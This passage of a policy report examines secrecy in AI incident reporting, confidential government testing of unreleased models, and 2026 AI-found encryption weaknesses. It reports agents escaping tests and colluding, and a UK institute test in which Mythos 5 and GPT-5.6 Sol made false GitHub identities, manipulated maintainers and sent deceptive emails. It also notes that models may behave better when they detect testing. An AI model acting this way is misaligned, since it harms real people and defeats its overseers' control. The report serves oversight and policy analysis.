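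|---|---|---|
| Victim's public statement | Free to publish | Contract and clearance terms would probably forbid it |
| Victim's report to government | Told law enforcement | Must tell the Pentagon, usually within 72 hours |
| State reporting laws | Arguably no duty | No duty in practice |
| EU reporting duty | Doubtful | Very doubtful, and hard to carry out |
| Outside investigation | METR, with limits | Only investigators with security clearances |
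| State lawsuit | Under way | Federal government could invoke the state secrets privilege |

Secrecy would least affect the contractor's duty to report to the Pentagon, which applies when an intrusion affects sensitive defence information. The government would therefore learn about the attack quickly, and probably in more detail than California would from a report under SB 53. Officials could also brief congressional committees in private.

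Most of the duties to report to anyone else would have no effect. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and federal rules on classified information would override state law anyway. In Europe, the exclusion for military use might remove the duty to report. Even if it did not, OpenAI could hardly send a classified report to the EU.

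Two narrower duties might still require the contractor to disclose something about the incident. If the agents took personal data, state laws would generally require the contractor to notify the people affected, but the notices would not have to mention AI. A publicly traded contractor would also have to disclose a cybersecurity incident that was important to investors. The US Attorney General can delay that disclosure on national-security grounds, and the contractor must leave out classified information.

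Secrecy would be easier to justify in this version. In the real incident, agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If they had done the same with aircraft designs, the Pentagon would need time to find and remove the copies before disclosure alerted foreign spies to them. That could justify keeping the incident secret for a few weeks, and the designs for much longer. It would not justify hiding from other AI companies that agents in a test had escaped and worked together, because those companies could be running similar tests.

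The agents would also have left traces with people who had no contract to stop them from talking about what they found. In the real incident, the agents used accounts on four other online services, as well as public websites for sharing text and screenshots. But the owners of such services would see only fragments, and would have little reason to connect them to a Pentagon test. The story might still come out, though probably later and less completely, as with the German wiki.

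### Reporting to a national-security agency

With a national reporting system, the government could learn about incidents that the state laws miss. Ortega's proposal, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would require developers to report incidents within 24 hours. It would also let a government agency coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to documents and some of the model's inner workings, and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

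These powers would have been valuable in July 2026. An agency could have examined how OpenAI handled the warnings in May, an examination METR had agreed not to make. It could also have made other companies check their test environments. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

But the proposal covers only models released to the public, so OpenAI would not have had to write a national security case, the safety argument that determines what counts as an incident, for its research model. The agency might therefore have heard only about the smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol. Extending the proposal to models that developers use internally looks essential after the Hugging Face break-in, and Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for them.

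The proposal would do much less for everyone else. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) summarises the steps, which all take place between AI developers and the government, and none involves telling the public, the victims or other countries. An ordinary customer might benefit from a fix the agency ordered, much as banks benefited from a cipher that resisted an attack they had never heard of. But nobody outside could check whether the agency had acted, and foreign companies with similar models might never get the fix.

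Ortega bases the proposal on existing US systems for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, which differ in how open they are. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on air accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts most notices of events at civilian plants. The federal programme for dangerous germs and toxins mainly publishes totals, and the law protects details about individual laboratories. A national-security agency would probably choose an approach closer to that of the germs and toxins programme.

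The proposal could require more openness without losing its main benefits. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. Congress could go further and require the agency to notify victims immediately and to publish an unclassified account within, say, six months. Without a fixed deadline, the agency could keep postponing publication, because almost any hacking incident will have some detail that is still sensitive.

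## Confidential government testing of unreleased AI models

Governments test unreleased AI models to find dangers before they cause incidents. CAISI and the NSA do this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. Sharing models is officially voluntary, and developers expect the testers to keep trade secrets and unfixed flaws confidential. In 2026 the US government made its testing more secret, while the British institute published an account of an accident in one of its tests.

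### Who tests what, and who may publish

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web suggested that companies were partly trying to show cooperation before the government compelled it.

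| Tester | Main subjects | Basis for access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyberattack and weapons-related capabilities, security flaws | Voluntary agreements with companies | Its own reports until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause them |
| NSA | Cyberattack capabilities, measured with a classified benchmark | June 2026 executive order and an unpublished framework | No regular reports |
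| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack and biological capabilities, safeguards, misbehaviour by models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Selected results, without sensitive details |

Companies often summarise these tests in the documents they publish with a new model, so the public may read only the developer's version of what a government found.

Confidential testing can work well. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day of hearing about them and told the public later. The delay did not harm users, and an earlier announcement would have helped only attackers.

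CAISI also published its own findings. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats that account and names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

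Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June to object. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for revealing serious security flaws. If CAISI stopped publishing, American companies choosing a cheap Chinese model would lose one of the few detailed warnings from a source with no product to sell.

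### The June order and the unpublished framework

Before signing the executive order on 2 June, President Trump postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

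The 30 days come before a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and not necessarily before it releases the model to the public. Under the White House order, officials also help choose these partners, so they influence who can first use the new model to find and fix their own weaknesses. Agencies share their classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that the NSA considers its model dangerous without learning why.

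The framework was ready by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Three unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

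What outsiders know about the framework's contents also comes largely from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, gives these details:

- It covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. One source said that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions.
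- Companies should submit a model that is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.
- Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside the framework.

The limit on employees' access could be valuable, because companies use unreleased models internally for months and a dangerous one can do harm during that time. But it might also keep the company's safety researchers away from the model just before release. Because the framework excludes downloadable models, it does not cover the leading Chinese models, which worry US officials most.

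The order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework itself to be secret, so keeping it secret was a choice. There is good reason to classify the benchmark, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass or to look less capable than it is. But officials could publish the framework's scope, deadlines and grounds for appeal without revealing the questions.

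On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They complained that secrecy favours the biggest developers, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models.

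### Models that the government has held back

On 6 December VandeHei reported in Axios that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". This is the most striking and least supported claim about the secret reviews. The article gives no source for it, even an anonymous one, and names no models, companies or dates. Constantin (2026) repeated the claim the same day in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* and noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

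VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and "occasionally slows" them, but he attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole. His report therefore does not establish that the NSA has a veto. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials kept it quiet, but he still considered it "smart, proactive thinking".

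Three episodes from earlier in 2026 make the claim plausible. The best documented concerns two of Anthropic's models. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, so Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. In June the company publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the newer Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which could have stopped some of its researchers from working on the problem. Anthropic disabled both models. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

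The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If so, the government had shut down a product over a problem its competitors shared, but if the shared weaknesses were serious, users of those other models needed a warning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that export law lets the department send such letters privately, and criticizes this for leaving industry and the public "in the dark". The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it. In an interview with PBS, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called it the first case "that we know about" of its kind, a sensible qualification because another company might have complied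 quietly.

The evidence for the other two episodes is thinner. The Next Web reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more organisations in the spring. In late June OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). VandeHei's "several models" may be these, in which case the public already knew of most of them, or they may include others that nobody outside the government and the companies has heard of.

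The order says that it creates no mandatory licence. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that it results in a licensing system anyway, with requirements that nobody knows, including the officials who run it. The licensing claim seems about right, because a company can hardly treat an official's request as optional when the same government can take its product off the market by private letter. The claim that nobody knows the requirements is hard to prove while the framework is secret.

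### The British institute's accident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, tried to manipulate maintainers of real projects there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, but said these came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It said it did not fully understand why the models had done this.

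The institute had made all this public by 6 August, when Nolan described it, so the public waited about five weeks at most. Anyone running similar tests could learn from the disclosure that a model with internet access may act against real people and organisations. A report sent only to ministers and the companies would not have reached these other testers.

The institute had reasons besides principle to be open. Outsiders held some of the evidence, as with the Hugging Face break-in, and GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar accidents in the previous few weeks, so another admission was less embarrassing. Still, the institute published facts that reflected badly on its own precautions, and said it was building new network controls and live monitoring. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI cut off the institute's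 access in response.

### The case for closer secrecy

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) calls for more government secrecy, although he has written at length about the harms of excessive secrecy. He argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI companies, and that the first country to build AI with general human-level abilities could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes how attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. He thinks the government cannot wait, because secure facilities take years to build while models improve within months.

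Arnold proposes three levels. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information, but the state would enforce secrecy for the weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, a new classification system would treat the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances, and the government would audit the data centres.

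His worry about theft has held up well. AI Frontiers notes that Google rated the security of Gemini 2.5 at level two on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, and that only level five would stop the most skilled state hackers. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported more than a year later, in December 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to such hackers.

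Another argument for giving the government early, confidential access to models is defensive. If officials learn that a model can break into a common type of industrial controller, they can help the manufacturer fix the flaw before criminals get the model. OpenAI adds that only the government has classified intelligence about threats and the secure facilities to test for them. Semafor accepts that nobody would trust secret approvals of medicines, but replies that no agency can yet certify an AI model as safe. On this view, the framework mostly gives the government advance notice of new capabilities, including ones it may want to use in its own attacks. That would justify keeping what officials learn secret. But if they also use that information to block models, they are acting as a regulator and owe the public more explanation than an intelligence agency would.

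The risk of theft is mainly a reason to hide weights, algorithms and detailed instructions. A thief gains very little from reading that a model made fake accounts during a test. Arnold's top level poses a problem because a good incident report explains why a model misbehaved, and that explanation may involve how the company trained it. Once training methods are state secrets, officials could classify most of the report.

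### Proposals for a classified national project

Some proposals would bring AI development itself inside the government. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over the most advanced AI work by about 2028, and argued that only state-level security could keep the results from China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Arnold thinks such a full programme may not be necessary.

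A national AI project would do more to hide incidents than any testing agreement. Officials cannot now classify most of what private companies learn about their own models, because the government does not own that information. In a national project, the government would own all of it. From the first day, officials could classify an agent's escape from a test or a model's attempt to deceive its trainers, and engineers with clearances could not then warn colleagues elsewhere.

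A project could still be safer in some respects. It could slow down without losing customers, and its engineers could share dangerous findings with one another more freely than rival companies do. But if its managers were racing China, they would face the same pressure to ignore bad results, and fewer outsiders could object. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that rivals would notice a project of this size and might try to sabotage it, so the United States could suffer the drawbacks of secrecy without getting much protection.

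### Who checks the testers

Critics of the framework come from different political camps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the September letter, wrote that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears an arbitrary licensing system run "behind closed doors". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". Their remedies differ, but all three object to secrecy that keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

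Outside scrutiny matters because the science of testing models is still immature. A benchmark can miss a capability if the testers write poor instructions, and a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Academic researchers often find such errors in published benchmarks. Only the few people with access can criticise a classified benchmark, and several of them work for the companies or agencies involved.

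The NSA uses frontier models as well as testing them, and The Next Web reported that it was already using Mythos in the spring. In a memorandum signed three days after the June order, the president told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool may be slow to report its dangers, or may prefer that others not have it. Nothing public shows that the NSA has misjudged a model for either reason, but the public could not easily find out if it had.

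A regulator that works in secret can also hide its own accidents. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The NSA has lost dangerous tools before. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. One of them used a flaw in Windows that, according to press reports, the NSA had exploited for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the fix. The NSA has given no full public account of how it lost the tools.

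If the British institute's accident had happened at the NSA, officials could have classified the report because it described a model's ability to attack software. The maintainers and GitHub might have noticed fake accounts without learning that a government test had created them. Section 1.7's ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment would be of little use, because the report would contain sensitive detail.

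The government could reduce this risk without publishing its benchmark. It could tell victims promptly when a test harms them, publish the number of models it has delayed, and give the general reason for each delay once the danger has passed. Congress could also authorize a cleared reviewer from outside the NSA to see the tests and publish a verdict, much as METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in after examining OpenAI's records. Officials would lose some freedom to act quietly, and China might learn from a published delay which company had made a breakthrough. Publishing the figures only once a year would partly address that concern.

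## The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

In 2026, researchers testing unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, which asked for a pause in the research and said nothing publicly for months. On 2 December, US agencies warned of the discoveries without naming the weak algorithms. These are findings rather than incidents because there is no public evidence that anyone has used them in an attack. Officials had good reasons to withhold the details, but outsiders have had to rely on hints and rumours to decide what to replace and how fast.

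### Encryption and the post-quantum standards

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and power grids.

A browser and a bank agree on a key with public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, the calculation is multiplying two large primes. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the user picks a secret number *k*, adds together *k* copies of a fixed point *G* on a curve, and publishes the result, *kG*. On a standard 256-bit curve, the best published way to recover *k* takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far too many for any computer. Both methods also produce the digital signatures on payments and software updates.

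A large enough quantum computer could reverse both calculations quickly. Nobody has built one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already approved replacement algorithms. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. These algorithms run on ordinary computers, and the main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is hard. Because their mathematics is different, they also avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found.

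### From private reports to a public warning

VandeHei reports that in the summer the companies began telling the NSA and CAISI about their progress. They said they had not cracked encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power. In June President Trump had signed an executive order to speed up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography. It is unclear whether the companies' early results influenced the order.

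Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources.

On 30 November Anthropic published a different finding, a theoretical quantum attack on certain lattices. It had first shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, judged that the attack would need quantum resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Outsiders could reach that verdict within days because they had the papers, which they did not have for the secret findings. Many people at first confused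 the published attack with those findings.

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use today. It urged operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their transition immediately. The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster transition. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

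Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses. The companies described them as flaws that had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They said they had reported the flaws promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

| Who | What they learned | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | AI could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | From summer 2026 | Private talks with the companies |
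| CISA and the White House cyber office | Discoveries affect some cryptography in use | By 2 December | – |
| Britain | The discovery is new, valid and affects algorithms in use | By 3 December | Classified channels |
| Other allies | – | – | – |
| China | – | – | – |
| Cloudflare | Something its chief executive called "a big deal" | By 3 December | A briefing |
| Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle | – | – | – |
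| The public | AI companies found weaknesses, then which companies | 2 and 5 December | Official and company statements |

A dash means that none of the accounts cited here covers the point; someone may still have been told. The details for Britain come from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Banks in Germany and Japan use the same algorithms as banks in London, so it matters a good deal whether the US government told other allies as much as it told Britain.

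Some experts inside the US government may also have known little. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a single short statement on 3 December. NIST said it was still confident in the post-quantum standards, but apparently based this on Anthropic's published papers. CAISI is part of NIST, so some NIST staff had known about the secret work for months, but the staff who write the standards may not have.

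### Rumours about the affected algorithms

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery, leaving the public to guess at them. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know more have sworn to keep it secret and risk losing access to further information if they talk.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, made the most detailed assessment, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that an ordinary computer could run the attack. He based this on the fact that the news came from AI companies, the lack of any mention of progress in building quantum computers, and which algorithms the NSA's guidance told operators to remove. Security expert Bruce Schneier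 then wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of these curves, was broken.

The guidance is weak evidence for this. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. The agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. Schneier's anonymous source is better evidence, but may be repeating someone else's guess.

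Accounts also differ on whether RSA is affected. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the companies had not broken RSA-2048, a common version. Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing what he knew. If the Financial Times is right, a company short of money could safely replace its elliptic curves first, but no official has said so.

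The word "broken" adds to the confusion because cryptographers often use it for any algorithm that can be attacked in fewer steps than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry out the attack. If a new method cut the work on a 256-bit curve from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup>, about 270 million times fewer, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. The same machine could finish an attack of 2<sup>70</sup> steps in about 20 minutes. The public does not know whether the secret weaknesses are closer to the first case or the second.

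### How serious the agencies thought it was

The NSA's two statements of 2 December seem to conflict. In its own release, the agency called the discoveries, together with concerns about quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In its joint statement with the other agencies, it said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two and got no reply from any of the agencies, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

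Both statements could be true. The NSA's release was for people who run classified and military networks, where some secrets must be kept for decades. The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An attack that became practical in 2031 would endanger a spy named in a message from 2026, but would do little harm to someone who checked a bank balance in 2026. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and that the threat would remain "the domain of national security".

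The agencies did not explain any of this, so experts had to, Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. The experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Officials could have said, without identifying an algorithm, how long secrets were likely to remain safe.

### Conflicting accounts of the pause

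The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency also wanted a small team in close contact with it to do any further work. Reuters' sources said that Google had paused too, but VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied.

The Reuters account is more specific, giving a month for both Anthropic and Google, but it relies on two people whose motives are unknown. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing models for cryptographic skill before release and repeated Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company might also stop looking for new attacks but keep measuring how dangerous its next model is, in which case it could truthfully say either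 that it had paused or that it was still working.

### Bitcoin and the hurry to upgrade

The warning caused a decline in the value of bitcoin that Reuters called dramatic. Bitcoin's owners control their money with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, though not P-256. Anyone who could work out an owner's secret number could spend that owner's coins. The oldest wallets are the most exposed because their public keys have been visible from the start, while many newer formats hide the key until the owner spends the money. On 3 December, four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer formats, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The owners were probably protecting themselves, although the timing could be a coincidence.

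When only some people are told about a finding like this, they can profit at the expense of those who were not told, a problem that did not arise with nuclear accidents. Those who knew before 2 December could have sold bitcoin early to buyers who did not know. But if officials had named bitcoin's curve, the price could have fallen much further, and the owners of lost or forgotten wallets could have done nothing about it.

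The warning also did some good by prompting Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to speed up their moves to stronger encryption. Soghoian worries that other organisations will now rush to upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing computers for the year 2000. A rushed upgrade can take important systems down, and a company that doesn't know which algorithm is weak may spend its money on the wrong system first.

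### The NSA's proposed rules

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter controls and had shared a draft with AI companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

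Existing secrecy law is of little use to the NSA here because it mostly does not cover what private companies discover on their own. Companies might accept the rules voluntarily, as they reportedly accepted the pause. The Commerce Department might also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. According to Reuters, a clearance requirement would be the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption.

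Serious arguments support the proposals. Only a few companies have models that can do this work, so rules for those companies could remove much of the near-term danger. A limit on commercial users would stop criminals from renting the ability to find an attack. Chinese spies would also find it harder to steal from a small team in a secure building than from several large companies. And the NSA has the mathematicians to judge whether an attack is real, so if it saw one early, it could warn the operators of military networks that depend on the weak algorithm.

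Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports a leading role for the government in code-breaking research. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called it a "huge national security issue" and a special case because the government's interest is so strong. He said officials were right to decide how the work is done and "who sees what when". This is a good argument for giving the government a say, but it does not explain why the NSA should decide alone, since the departments responsible for banks and hospitals also have a strong interest.

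Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is surely right in the long run, but a rule that delays a rival by a year or two could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time.

Goldwasser accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully, particularly when defenders need time. She objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptographers learn to trust an algorithm by watching many people fail to break it. Her company, Duality Technologies, sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. The world is moving to lattice-based standards that AI has only begun to test. If American companies stop looking for attacks on these standards, they may not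 find a flaw until after everybody has switched.

Foreign researchers could lose the most. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers from outside the United States might see their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. AI companies, which employ experts from many countries, would have to seek exemptions or restrict the research to American staff. Excluding foreign researchers would be a large loss in cryptography, since Biham and Shamir, who made differential cryptanalysis public, are both Israeli.

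Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. This applies most clearly to the limits on commercial users. A hospital's security team and a criminal might ask a model the same question about an old algorithm, and the model cannot easily tell them apart, as Hugging Face found in July. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography, so they may soon find out how often those safeguards hinder defenders.

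The first look seems the easiest of the three proposals to defend, as long as it comes with a deadline and a duty to warn the people at risk. The clearance requirement seems the hardest to defend, because it would exclude many of the people who could find the next flaw.

### Rediscovery time and repair time

Secrecy protects people only if they can replace the weak algorithms before a rival finds the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put China's AI models only 90 days behind American ones. A rival that needed exactly 90 days from the public warning on 2 December would have the attack by 2 March 2027.

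The table compares this with the dates by which organisations plan to finish switching. It treats a deadline of "2030" as the end of that year.

| Systems | Target | Months after the warning | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Mid-2027 | 7 | 4 |
| Britain's highest-priority systems; exchange of keys on the most important US government systems | 2030 | 49 | 46 |
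| Signatures on the most important US government systems | 2031 | 61 | 58 |
| All other US government systems | 2035 | 109 | 106 |

On these figures, even the fastest companies would be exposed for four months and many government systems for years. The exposure could also start earlier than the figures assume. The companies that found the weaknesses did so well before December, so a rival 90 days behind them might already have found the same ones.

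However, 90 days is a poor estimate of how long rediscovery takes. It describes the general ability of AI models, and a rival also has to ask the right question, recognise a correct answer and have enough computing power to use it. The American companies used unreleased models, which may be further ahead of China's than their public ones are. Still, there are reasons to expect rediscovery soon. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within a few months, although they have not said whether these were the same. Every rival can learn where to look from the rumours about 256-bit curves, and a spy might steal the answer. A head start of 16 years, like the one IBM and the NSA had with differential cryptanalysis, is therefore unlikely. Several months to a few years seems a more reasonable guess.

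To see when a delay of that length helps, it is useful to borrow a rule that the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed for quantum computers. Let *x* be the time a message must stay secret, *y* the time until its sender switches to new encryption, and *z* the time until an adversary can break the old kind. An adversary who records messages now will be able to read some of them too early if

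*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose that withholding the details stretched *z* to 60 months. A company that switched in seven months could then protect any secret that needed to last up to 53 months. A British agency that switched at the end of 2030, after 49 months, could protect only those that needed to last up to 11 months. If *z* were three months, neither could protect a message sent just before switching, even if it had to stay secret for only one day.

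Signatures are easier to protect. An attacker who learns to forge them can't install a false software update in the past, so *x* is effectively zero, and the owner only has to switch before the attack exists. But the NSA warns that some devices have signature checks built into their hardware, which may be difficult or impossible to update. A few extra months are of little use to the owners of these devices.

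Web browsers are among the easiest systems to update, because a few companies can update them automatically. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, a deadline for the NSA's own new standards falls on 1 January 2027. The agency has told buyers to write those standards into their contracts.

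Withholding the method of attack can help, especially where defenders can act quickly without knowing it. A website can adopt a post-quantum standard without understanding the attack, as banks did with DES. Keeping the weakness itself secret is much harder to justify, since nobody hurries to replace an algorithm that still seems sound. If the private talks began in July, most organisations lost about five months of preparation time. Officials may have needed some of that time to check the results and write their guidance, but they would have had trouble justifying five more months.

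The pause has also set research at Anthropic back by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources. A rival that started 90 days behind and did not pause would now be only about 30 days behind in this field. The delay would be worthwhile if it prevented a theft, but the companies could have used the time to learn which of the older algorithms were still safe.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

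The US government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal a security flaw it has found or keep it for spying. Under a charter that the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments, including civilian ones such as Commerce, weigh how widely people use the flawed product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it would be to intelligence agencies. The NSA runs the secretariat.

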